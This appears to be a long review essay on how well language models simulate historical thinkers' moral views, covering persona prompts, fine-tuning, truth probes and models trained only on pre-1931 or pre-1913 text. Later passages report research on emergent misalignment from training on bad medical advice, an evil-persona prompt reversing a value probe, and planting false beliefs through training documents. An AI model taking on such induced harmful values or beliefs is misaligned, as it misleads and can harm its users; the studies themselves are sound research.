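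Suppose someone asks whether an Athenian may keep a Corinthian soldier whom he bought as a slave after a battle. An ordinary buyer would probably have said yes, since by custom the victors owned whatever they captured. Aristotle would have had to ask whether the soldier was a slave by nature, and on his own principles he might have said no. A philosopher working in Aristotle's tradition today would say that no one may own another person, because modern virtue ethics keeps his account of character and habit but rejects natural slavery.

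Each of these could be the right answer, depending on whether the request was for an ordinary Athenian, Aristotle himself or Aristotelian reasoning. A chat model told to "answer as an Aristotelian" may well condemn slavery in the language of virtue and flourishing. That would be sound advice for a reader in 2026. But a student who wanted to know what Aristotle taught would get a reversion to modern morals, which would be hard to spot because all the vocabulary is Aristotle's.

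### Picking out the real Dennett

In the early 2020s, Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby and David Schwitzgebel fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They nicknamed the result DigiDan. Dennett was alive and willing to answer questions, an advantage that scholars of Aristotle don't have. They asked him ten philosophical questions, then asked DigiDan each one four times. Readers saw the five short answers to a question and had to pick Dennett's.

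Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked correctly 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs had a similar success rate. Another 98 people without that background, who had to find the answer written by a human philosopher, did hardly better than chance.

GPT-3 is long outdated, so we can't infer from these rates how well a current model would do. The gap between the groups of readers is more likely to persist in newer models. People who haven't read a thinker can barely tell him from an imitation, so a student's impression that a simulated Kant sounds like Kant is very weak evidence that it does.

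The experts' score is hard to interpret because an expert could have recognised the real answer by its prose, even when the philosophy in the other four was sound. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) judges in retrospect that the model captured Dennett's content better than his style, which had a wit the model lacked.

On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. One of these questions was whether anybody could build a robot that has beliefs. DigiDan replied that some existing robots have them, and 11 of the 25 experts took this for Dennett's answer. Only five chose his actual reply, in which he recommended the old-fashioned method, "have a baby", and denied that such machines have beliefs.

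Schwitzgebel doesn't blame the experts, who had compared the answers with the position Dennett defended for most of his career. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was famous for holding that a thing has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational believer, and he included chess machines. He became much more sceptical about AI towards the end of his life, but those later writings are a small part of his work.

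If Dennett had not been there to answer, the experts would presumably have approved DigiDan's reply, and nobody would have learned that Dennett disagreed with it. Historical thinkers normally can't be consulted, so specialists can judge whether an answer fits what a thinker wrote, but not what he would have said to a question he never faced. The case also suggests naming a date along with the philosopher, since a model trained on a whole career may average the views of someone who changed his mind.

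Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a digital replica of him, describes a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote its subject. A model asked for a Stoic's opinion of social media has to say something new, and the more it invents, the less material a specialist has to check the answer against.

### A Socrates made from an encyclopedia

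In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to give a model a historical person's memories instead of his writings. Their nine characters included Socrates, Julius Caesar, Cleopatra, Beethoven and two from the Harry Potter books. For each character, they gave GPT-3.5 a biography, usually from Wikipedia, and had it list scenes that had probably occurred in that person's life. GPT-3.5 then wrote the scenes as scripts, with dialogue and the main character's private thoughts. Socrates got about 1,600 scenes, totalling some 900,000 words.

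The team fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small model, on each character's scenes. These included fewer than a hundred "protective" scenes per character, in which someone presses the character about a subject he could not know and he is baffled. The protective scenes taught the model to act ignorant of things from after the character's time. The model playing Beethoven answered a request for computer code when trained without them, but responded by asking what the words meant when trained with them.

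Shao and colleagues then interviewed the models. ChatGPT helped write about a hundred questions for each character and also conducted longer conversations, following up when an answer was evasive. GPT-3.5 scored the replies from 1 to 7 on memory, personality, values, freedom from later knowledge, and stability over a long conversation. The trained models beat two prompted models of the same size on every measure except values, and did about as well overall as ChatGPT, a much larger model. Shao and colleagues report that their models "struggled to reflect the values of the character", and suspect that shorter answers gave GPT-3.5 less evidence to judge.

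Another possible explanation is how the training text was made. A short biography records what Socrates did and a few things he is supposed to have believed, so GPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2023, had to supply his thoughts in most of the 1,600 scenes. The values in the text were therefore partly ones the model attributed to him.

No expert read the answers. The team argued that human marking was too difficult because it takes a thorough knowledge of each character, but that knowledge would have exposed an error in one of their own examples. When asked about his parents, the model playing Beethoven answered that his mother had helped him in his early years in Vienna, "where she worked as a seamstress". The researchers praise the reply as closer to how a real person would answer, but Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna.

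### Telling a model which value comes first

A user can also state the principle that should decide the matter instead of naming a thinker. Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, call this instruction an ethical policy and define it as a ranking of values. They wrote policies for four dilemmas. In one, Monica must decide whether to let her friend Aisha be first author of a research paper. Monica did most of the work, but Aisha, who fell ill, needs to be first author to get into a doctoral programme.

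Each policy had versions at three levels of detail. The last column gives GPT-4's average agreement, across all four dilemmas, with the verdict the researchers thought the policy required.

| Detail | Example of a policy | GPT-4's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | Loyalty over objective impartiality | 88.2% |
| Values and the relationships they apply to | Loyalty towards a friend over professional impartiality | 95.8% |
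| Values and the people involved | Loyalty towards her friend Aisha over objectivity towards scientific norms of publishing | 95.8% |

The policies were based on virtues, duties or consequences, and each was paired with one that reversed its ranking, giving 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 policies for each dilemma. This pairing makes the test informative, because a model that gave the same verdict whatever the policy would be right half the time. GPT-3 more or less did that and scored 53.2 per cent. GPT-4 averaged 93.3 per cent, so it must have changed its verdict when the ranking changed, although without a policy it had told Monica to refuse every time.

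However, the researchers chose the correct verdicts themselves. Five annotators given the same task each agreed with those verdicts on only 45 to 51 of the 72 combinations of dilemma and policy.

GPT-4 also failed to follow one kind of policy. Rajesh, who eats meat, can deceive his prospective neighbours in an Indian village to get a house near his work, or respect their beliefs and live farther away. GPT-4's default answer was that he should take the house. Its answer was the same when the prompt stated that Rajesh put compassion for his neighbours' beliefs above justice, and the reason it gave was that he could respect their beliefs and keep his diet. The five models combined followed the virtue policies only 42.2 per cent of the time on this dilemma. It was the only one of the four dilemmas that set a community's customs against individual choice, and people in most past societies would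 have expected custom to matter a great deal.

All five models are obsolete, but the distinction between a policy and a doctrine still matters because a policy supplies part of the reasoning. The policy "Loyalty over impartiality" nearly settles what Monica should do, while a model given the doctrine prompt "Answer as a Confucian" has to work out which values a Confucian would rank first and then apply them.

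### Naming a doctrine

Models favour some doctrines over others even when they aren't asked to use a particular one. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five leading families had to label the ethical framework behind each of their answers. They labelled at least three quarters of the answers either "utilitarian" or "deontological". Utilitarians judge an act by the welfare it produces. Deontologists judge it by duties and rules, and the best known of them is Kant. *MoReBench* (2025), which includes 150 examples for testing whether models can reason within five philosophical theories, found that models similarly favoured Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

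The answers themselves differ less than those labels suggest. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave classic dilemmas to models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the models stressed the same things, mainly avoiding harm and being fair, so a doctrine in the prompt has to compete with those defaults.

It does change the reasons a model gives. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, asked three small models for a decision and a short explanation, first neutrally and then under Kantian or utilitarian ethics. A larger model scored every answer for both doctrines. It gave 0 to 2 points for using the doctrine's standard, for applying it to the case and for making it support the conclusion, then divided the total by six. Merely naming the doctrine earned nothing. To see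 whether an instruction moved an answer towards the requested doctrine, and not just towards more moral talk in general, they calculated

selectivity = change in the requested doctrine's score − change in the rival's score

Suppose a request for Kant raises an answer's Kantian score from 2/6 to 5/6 and lowers its utilitarian score from 3/6 to 1/6. The selectivity is the rise plus the fall, 3/6 + 2/6, or about 0.83. The actual averages on the first eight situations were between 0.75 and 1, whether the prompt only named the doctrine or also defined it. Results on 24 more situations were within 0.1 of these averages.

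This is good evidence about reasons, but the scoring deliberately ignored whether the verdict was the one the doctrine requires. Xu and Sun point out that a Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, one because deception uses the friend as a mere means and the other because the lie would do more harm than good. The Kantian and the utilitarian disagree when a lie would save a life. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related worry that a model told to be a utilitarian will match the keyword to a stock phrase such as "maximize welfare" without reasoning any differently. The paper keeps the names of doctrines out of its prompts for that reason, but does not measure how often models do this.

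In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models for verdicts on 27 variations of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever usually saves some people but harms others. The prompt addressed the model as an ethics expert guided by one of ten outlooks, including utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and loyalty to family. The models gave 3,780 yes-or-no decisions with explanations, and the decisions varied considerably with the outlook.

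But a changed verdict may still be wrong. The team compared the models' decisions with votes the public had cast on a website, not with a specialist's view of what Kant or Aristotle would require. Some of the cases, such as a trolley heading for five lobsters, have no settled answer in any doctrine. Virtue ethics was among the outlooks that brought the models closest to the public vote, which may be a bad sign for somebody who wants Aristotle's morals rather than those of present-day internet users.

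So naming a doctrine reliably changes a model's argument, and stating a ranking of values can also change its verdict. None of these studies shows that naming a doctrine is enough to make a model reach a verdict that the doctrine requires but the model's developers would dislike. They also focus on Kant and the utilitarians, so they offer little guidance on Stoic, Confucian or religious prompts.

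A better test would use questions on which the canonical text and the model's default answer disagree. The death penalty is one example. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant insists that a society about to dissolve itself must first execute the last murderer in its prisons. A model asked to discuss the death penalty as Kant could talk about human dignity, conclude that the state may never kill, and still earn full marks for its Kantian reasoning. A Kant scholar would reject this as Kant's view but might accept it as a modern Kantian's, because some philosophers today argue against execution on Kantian grounds.

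### What specialists cannot judge

Specialists can judge whether an argument is recognisably Aristotle's or Kant's and whether the conclusion follows from it, but they can't tell from the doctrine how many of the philosopher's contemporaries accepted it, or whether those who did lived by it. Canonical texts survive partly because later readers valued them, which isn't evidence that they were popular when new. Very little survives from the opponents of slavery whom Aristotle was answering, and nobody knows how many Athenians agreed with them.

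The Stoic philosopher Seneca, a slave-owner, urged his readers to treat slaves as fellow human beings. In his forty-seventh letter to Lucilius, he laughs at people who think it degrading to dine with a slave, and describes households where slaves stand silent through the master's dinner and are beaten for coughing. A model could reproduce Seneca's advice well enough to satisfy any classicist, but it would be a mistake to take that advice for ordinary Roman morality, because Seneca was criticizing how masters commonly treated their slaves.

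## Measurements inside the model

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through the aether, an invisible substance that physicists of the time thought filled space. Out of character, the same model says there is no aether. The role may affect only the first reply, in which case the model may answer a follow-up question from a present-day view.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black looked for an answer to the title question in models' internal activity. Outsiders cannot inspect this activity in the leading commercial models, and the team worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, repeating the main tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They say a model "believes" a claim when its internal activity resembles its activity for true statements and it stands by the claim when challenged. They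 do not argue that it literally holds beliefs.

### Sorting claims by what the period accepted

The 15 characters include Darwin, Marie Curie, Machiavelli, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, along with generic figures such as a Victorian spiritualist and an Athenian chronicler. For each one, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 120 statements of every kind in this table, which uses Darwin as the example:

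| | Darwin would have accepted it | Darwin would have rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the aether carries light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both kinds are false today and cover similar topics, so if a role affects them differently, the reason should be that the character accepted one kind and not the other. The ground truth is a model's account of what people in 1882 thought, which a second model audited.

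### Four ways of producing a Darwin

The lightest method was a persona prompt that gave the character's name, date, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. The next method showed the model up to 32 questions and answers in which an unnamed person described his own life, and the model had to continue as that person. The team calls these questions and answers "wolf facts", after the big bad wolf.

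The third method was fine-tuning on 300 questions with answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character. For example, the Darwin character recalls damp vegetation in the forests of Brazil when asked for a smell that takes him back somewhere. Every character answered the same 300 questions, so few of the questions can have been about errors specific to one period.

Open Character Training, the heaviest method, comes from work on giving chat assistants a stable personality. The team wrote a short "constitution" describing each character's voice and worldview, and DeepSeek v4, a larger model, answered questions following it. The team then trained the smaller model to make those answers more probable and its own out-of-character answers less probable. Finally, they trained it on self-descriptions it had written in character. Both kinds of trained model also received the persona prompt during the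 tests.

With prompting alone, the model's answers about the character's name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in his life fitted his identity 100 per cent of the time. On open questions that tested worldview, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the prompted model averaged 59 on a scale from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character). Fine-tuning raised this to 86.8. With 32 facts and no name, the model adopted the identity half the time and scored 30.4 for worldview. It usually recognised famous people and never recognised some of the obscure ones.

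Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the worldview scores based on whether an answer sounded like the character, not whether it was correct for 1882, so a caricature could score well. Still, the gap between 100 and 59 suggests that a prompt can determine the speaker's name while leaving much of the assistant's outlook unchanged.

### How a truth probe works

As a model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A truth probe is a simple formula that combines those numbers into one score:

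s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x's are the model's internal numbers at the last word of the statement, and the w's are fixed weights. Sturgeon and colleagues ran 800 true and 800 false statements through the model and fitted the weights that best separated the two groups. They could then apply the formula to statements about the aether.

Raw scores have no natural unit, so the team converted some of them to a scale on which 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones:

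calibrated score = (s − average for false) / (average for true − average for false)

Suppose false statements average −2 and true ones average 2. A statement that scores −1.8 is 0.2 / 4 of the way from false to true, so its calibrated score is 0.05. Fine-tuning can change how a model represents truth, so the team generally fitted a new probe and reset the scale for the trained models.

### Backing down in character

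The team also tested how firmly a model held to a claim. They wrote a statement that people of the era believed into the conversation as though the model had just made it, and a user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified the model's response as defending the claim, retracting it, hedging or making no sense.

The fine-tuned Llama models defended era-believed claims 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent for era-true claims and 0.5 per cent for era-false ones. The rate for era-believed claims was lower when the role came from a prompt or from examples, and it rose with each heavier method. In a second test, the models answered a follow-up question whose answer depended on whether the claim was true. The fine-tuned models reasoned from the era-believed claim 34.5 per cent of the time.

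The model often retracted a claim without leaving the role. In one exchange from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model, playing Darwin, asserts that the aether carries light waves. When the user challenges it, it replies, "I confess I am no physicist", and says that it should not have spoken with such certainty. The prose is still Victorian, so a reader who judged by style would notice nothing wrong.

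A single retraction proves little, because the real Darwin might have said much the same, and his persona prompt describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. The pattern across many claims is harder to explain that way. The models retracted accepted ideas that later turned out to be false much more readily than ideas that held up, although nobody in 1882 could know which were which. Some of the ideas that held up may have had better evidence at the time, but later knowledge is the obvious explanation for so large a difference. Prompted cutoffs had a similar problem, with models using later events that the question had not mentioned.

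Open Character Training raised the defence rate for era-believed claims to 62.3 per cent, and the models reasoned from those claims 70.1 per cent of the time. They also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the untrained model, as a model playing a person from 1882 should. Part of the change was stubbornness, since the defence rate for era-false claims also rose, to 13.5 per cent. On Qwen, the defence rate for era-believed claims rose less, from 17.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning to 41.6 per cent after Open Character Training.

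### Small shifts and several rulers

Ordinary fine-tuning changed very little inside the model. Era-believed statements rose by 0.05 on the scale from false to true and ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for era-true statements. The role changed the model's answers about the aether, but the probe still placed the aether on the false side.

The paper compares this with +0.124 for Open Character Training, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Elsewhere in the paper, +0.124 is how much further era-believed statements moved than era-false ones, whereas +0.05 is the movement of era-believed statements alone. A fairer comparison uses the difference in movement between the two kinds of statement at layer 56, deeper in the model, where it was +0.201 after character training and within 0.04 of zero after ordinary fine-tuning.

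The choice of layer matters because the probes were trained on plain text but tested on text in chat format. On Llama, a plain-text probe ranked a true statement in chat format above a false one 92 per cent of the time at layer 56, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The +0.124 comes from layer 30, so the layer-56 figure is more reliable.

That figure depends on the probe and scale used. The difference at layer 56 shrinks to +0.04 with the untrained model's probe and scale, and grows to +0.39 with the same probe but a new scale. All three values are positive, so character training probably did shift something related to truth, but the size of the shift is uncertain.

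For prompting, the appendix reports changes in raw scores, which are not comparable with those on the scale from 0 to 1. At layer 30, a persona prompt lowered the score of every kind of statement. Simple truths fell by 2.38, era-false statements by 1.88 and era-believed ones by 0.91. The general fall may mean only that a long prompt changes the format, which is why the team looks at how far one kind of statement falls compared with another:

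protection gap = change for era-believed − change for era-false

At layer 30 this gives −0.91 + 1.88, or 0.97. At the more reliable layer 56, the gap for prompting was 0.86, and it was positive for all 15 characters. A prompt therefore sets the errors that the character would have accepted apart from other errors inside the model, as well as changing the model's wording, but it does not move them into the region of true statements.

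The size of this gap is a poor measure of how deeply a model adopts a role. At layer 56, the gap was 0.93 for ordinary fine-tuning and only 0.56 for character training, although the character-trained models defended claims believed in the era more than four times as often. The ranking of the methods by gap also changed between versions of the study. The repository of an earlier version, *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), lists Qwen's gap as 2.07 for prompting and 0.55 for fine-tuning. In the later paper, which uses a different layer and scale, fine-tuning has the larger gap.

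The gap also does not always depend on the particular character. When the team gave 32 facts from the other characters' lives to Llama, the gap was 0.67, compared with 0.88 for facts about the right person. Non-biographical encyclopedia facts produced a gap of 0.33 to 0.36. Most of the facts about other characters also came from people of the past, so Llama may have been responding more to an earlier time than to Darwin himself. In Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

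### Truth or plausibility?

A probe that separates true from false statements may have learned something that only correlates with truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text. This would matter a good deal for statements about the aether, which can be false and still read like a textbook, since many respectable books once described the aether as fact.

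The starting score of the era-believed statements gives the worry some support. If fine-tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.43, it must have been about 0.38, more than a third of the way from false to true. So even before fine-tuning, the probe evidently did not score these statements like ordinary falsehoods.

The team replies that the model represents what a character would endorse separately from what is true. They trained another probe to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones, and it was right 95.2 per cent of the time. The cosine between its direction and the truth probe's was −0.003, no more than two random directions would give (identical directions have a cosine of 1, and unrelated ones 0). This is good evidence that the truth probe does not simply detect what Darwin would say. It could still be detecting plausibility, which the second probe was not trained to detect.

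Their comparison of individual statements is a better answer to the objection. The fine-tuned model defended statements that scored one standard deviation below average about 7 per cent of the time, and those that scored one standard deviation above about 27 per cent of the time. Plausible statements might both score higher and be easier to defend, so the team repeated the analysis using how much training had changed each score. The link remained, but it is weak, with a correlation of 0.15, and it rests on readings from layer 30.

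A model's behaviour can also differ from what its probe readings suggest. In a further test, the team trained Llama on about 7,000 answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. On the probe, era-believed statements moved 0.17 towards true, several times as far as with ordinary fine-tuning, but the model defended them only 3.3 per cent of the time.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* objects more generally that current tests cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief. A student may not need to know the difference. If a simulated officer of 1800 defends duelling when challenged and reasons from his code of honour for the rest of the conversation, he has done what the student asked, whatever the result of a probe. The post suggests testing with harmful beliefs, which a model might refuse to role-play, and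 the past moral beliefs in question are often harmful ones.

### From facts to morals

The statements given to the historical characters are essentially claims about facts. The instructions for writing them require claims that are false by modern scientific or historical consensus, and exclude religious claims, aesthetic opinions and anything still debatable. They also allow "social/philosophical assumptions since overturned", so a few statements may have a moral side. For example, "Women lack the intellect for politics" would qualify because it is a claim about women's abilities, but "Women ought not to vote" probably would not. Any conclusion about a model's moral beliefs in a period role is therefore inferred from how it handles factual claims.

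The inference is reasonable where a moral view depends on a factual claim. Aristotle defended slavery on the premise that some people cannot deliberate for themselves. If a model playing him represents that premise as false, it may well abandon the defence under questioning, just as a model playing Darwin abandoned the aether. But the officer and the clergyman of 1800 did not disagree about facts, so there is no obvious way to use a truth probe to find out which of them a model represents as right.

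Sturgeon and colleagues applied truth probes to openly moral statements in models with emergent misalignment, but not with the historical characters. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model harmful in general. They trained a Llama model on bad medical advice and then gave it statements on 13 subjects. False claims denying historical atrocities moved by +0.29 towards true, while a set of plainly moral claims, such as that torturing animals for entertainment is acceptable, moved by only +0.05.

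The training may have changed the model's view of history more than its morals. Alternatively, a probe trained on factual statements may measure moral ones poorly. The model defended false claims at high rates on every subject, which suggests the second explanation. However, the probes separated the approved statements from their opposites very well overall. An easy next step would be to test the same moral statements with the 15 historical characters.

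Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closer to measuring values. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, repeatedly choose which of two tasks to carry out, and used the choices to estimate how strongly each model favoured each task. They then trained a probe to predict these preferences from Gemma's internal activity. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's preferences.

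The team then took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and supplied a response carrying out each request. When Gemma acted as an ordinary assistant, the probe scored the harmless versions higher by 4.52 points. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful versions higher by 1.15 points. The reversal could have come from the words of the prompt alone, so the team trained a similar probe on a model that only encodes text. That probe still scored the harmless versions higher.

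A prompt can reverse an internal reading related to values, although in the Darwin study it hardly moved readings related to facts. This weakens any argument that a model's modern morals must persist when it plays a period role because its modern science does. However, an evil persona is an easy case because its values are the opposite of the assistant's. A tradesman of 1850 who sees no reason for his wife to keep her wages shares most of an assistant's values and differs on a few points. None of the personas tested was like him. The probe also predicted the evil persona's own preferences only weakly (correlation 0.24).

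Gilg and colleagues trained the preference probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones. Truth and preference may overlap inside a model, perhaps because an assistant learns to prefer saying true things. If so, a truth probe could be partly measuring what the speaker would want to say.

### What a longer conversation changes

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that role-play could change probe readings for factual claims too. They trained a probe to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, then told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe now scored wrong answers as more factual than right ones. Scores from a probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

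That could mean the probes were only tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore trained a new factual probe on ordinary and opposite-day examples together, so that it would ignore the instruction. They tested it on a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero.

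In another script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious. The readings swung back and forth as the copies took turns, so Lampinen and colleagues interpreted the changes as role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model represents. Stories clearly labelled as fiction changed the readings much less.

These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that role-play is shallow. One likely reason is the length of the conversations. Sturgeon's team tested single statements after a persona prompt, while the chakra conversation built up its claims over several turns, all on the subject of the test questions. Model size may also matter, since the smallest Gemma hardly changed. A student's half-hour discussion of slavery with a simulated planter is more like the chakra conversation. The planter's claims might become more firmly established in the model over the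 discussion, but no one has measured this with a historical character.

### What training adds

Training a model on information about a character's beliefs can have a different effect from putting the same information in the prompt. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment with claims of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". Qwen3-32B acted to a moderate extent as though X were true after researchers trained it on documents containing such claims, but not at all when they put the claims in the prompt. Training had much less effect when the false belief would have harmed a user, which is consistent with safety training causing reversion.

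For the historical characters, the difference between prompting and ordinary fine-tuning was smaller, and only Open Character Training produced a character who usually kept to his position under pressure. The training strengthened a present-day account of the character, because the researchers wrote the constitution and DeepSeek generated the sample answers. The Socrates whose life GPT-3.5 had scripted had the same weakness. A character trained on a mistaken idea of Victorian morals would presumably defend that idea just as firmly.

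Training can also make a model speak as someone from a past era, even if the training data doesn't describe such a person or name a date. Sturgeon and colleagues cite an experiment by Jan Betley and co-authors in which training on archaic bird names led a model to adopt the character of someone living in the 1800s. Archaic names are associated with speakers from the past, and training on them apparently made the model more likely to adopt such a character in general.

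Bird names contain no moral views on duelling, slavery or a wife's wages. If a model trained on them answers questions about these subjects as someone from the nineteenth century would, its answers must draw on what its earlier training associated with that period.

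## Models trained only on old text

A modern model learns about the nineteenth century largely from people who wrote about it later. Inference Magazine's *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model* points out that most training text dates from the last few years because the internet has grown so quickly. A persona prompt tells such a model not to use what it learned from recent text, while researchers who build a period model leave that text out of the training data.

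Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that commercial models "cannot forget" later events, however cleverly someone words the prompt. They compare such a model to a historian of the Munich agreement, who cannot un-know the war and the Holocaust. The model simulating the shopkeeper of October 1938 had the same problem. A model whose training text ended that month might still condemn the agreement, but only for reasons people had at the time.

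### Building talkie

When Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie in April 2026, it was the largest period model they knew of. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model from scratch on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The cutoff follows American copyright, which no longer covers works published through 1930. According to Highload's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, Duvenaud hopes to use the model to test long-range forecasting and to learn how people understood the wording of laws when legislators passed them.

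Training on this text produced a base model that could continue an old newspaper column but was a poor conversation partner. Ready-made post-training data would have taught it the knowledge and manners of a present-day chat assistant, so Levine and colleagues made their own in three steps:

1. They turned old reference works into questions and answers. Etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias suit this because their entries already follow a regular pattern. One of them was *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859).
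2. They set the model a range of tasks, such as summarising a document, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies. Training then made the preferred replies more probable. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie, kept the better ones and trained talkie on those.

The team also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation, so any difference between the two models should come from the text. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The team suspects that badly transcribed pages and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

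### TypewriterLM, Ranke-4B and ProgressGym

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model whose training text stops a year before the First World War. Almost 98 per cent of the text comes from digitised books in Harvard's libraries, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The collection has only 54 billion tokens, so training went over it about two and a half times.

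The novelty is in the post-training. Luo and colleagues think that a modern model's phrasing carries modern habits even when somebody tells it to write in an old style. So they constructed every answer from a passage written before 1913 and checked its vocabulary. If V(p) is the set of words in passage p, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", the rule is

accept answer y only if every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A

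If the passage reads "A dog that bites should be chained," the answer "Chain the dog that bites" passes because the rule allows small changes in word form. "A dangerous dog should be chained" fails because "dangerous" does not occur in the passage. Claude Opus wrote a question for each of the first 1,000 answers, and people checked the questions. Luo and colleagues then trained the base model to write questions itself, which gave them a second set of about 288,000 question-answer pairs.

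The rule restricts only vocabulary, so a modern opinion can pass if it is expressed in period words. The wording of the reverted tradesman's answer about his wife's wages, "She did the work, so the money ought to be hers", would have looked ordinary in 1850. TypewriterLM is better protected against modern opinions than it would be by the rule alone, because its answers derive from real documents. But a modern model ranked the candidate answers for quality, and it may have favoured those that a modern reader finds agreeable.

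Göttlich's team named Ranke-4B after Leopold von Ranke, the German historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was. The models in this family have cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev. Asking models with successive cutoffs the same moral question might show how the assumptions in print changed across a war or a depression. According to SourcePulse's *history-llms*, the team aims to change the moral judgements absorbed from old text as little as possible during post-training. Other groups have built period models in Polish, with a cutoff of 1918 (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026), and in Classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026).

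Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the earlier *ProgressGym* for a different purpose. They worry that AI systems will entrench the moral blind spots of the present, as such systems might have entrenched slavery had they existed earlier, and they want systems to learn from how morals have changed. To represent the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they took two sizes of Llama 3, a modern model, and trained each further on one century's text at a time, which gave them 18 models. They then taught the models to follow instructions with examples that GPT-4 had helped select as timeless and morally neutral.

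| Project | Parameters | Text | Starting point | Post-training material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | Before 1931 | Scratch | Old reference works, then feedback from Claude |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | Scratch | Answers built from old passages |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | Up to five dates, 1913–1946 | Scratch | Designed to leave moral judgements alone |
| ProgressGym | 8 and 70 billion | One century per model | Llama 3 | Modern examples chosen as neutral |

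The ProgressGym models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, which had already learned from the modern web, so they are not period models in the strict sense. A thirteenth-century version can still use what Llama 3 learned about that century from textbooks.

Qiu and colleagues wrote a questionnaire of 5,104 items to score the models on 19 moral dimensions, but the trend they discuss most fully comes from the texts. Religious content peaks in the sixteenth century and drops steeply after the seventeenth, which they connect with the Reformation and the Enlightenment. Part of the drop may come from the makeup of the archive. By their count, legal documents supply over two thirds of its characters. Most of these documents presumably date from recent centuries, and a statute has less religious content than a sermon, whatever the public believes. ProgressGym's tests use the historical models as the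 ground truth, so they cannot show whether a sixteenth-century model has sixteenth-century morals.

### Where the present gets back in

When Talkie's developers asked it who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed his New Deal laws. They attribute this knowledge to an earlier, smaller version in their main text, but to the 13-billion-parameter model in the caption to the exchange. They also report that the larger model has learned details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Willison says such material can get in through later text accidentally included in the training collection and through modern models used in fine-tuning.

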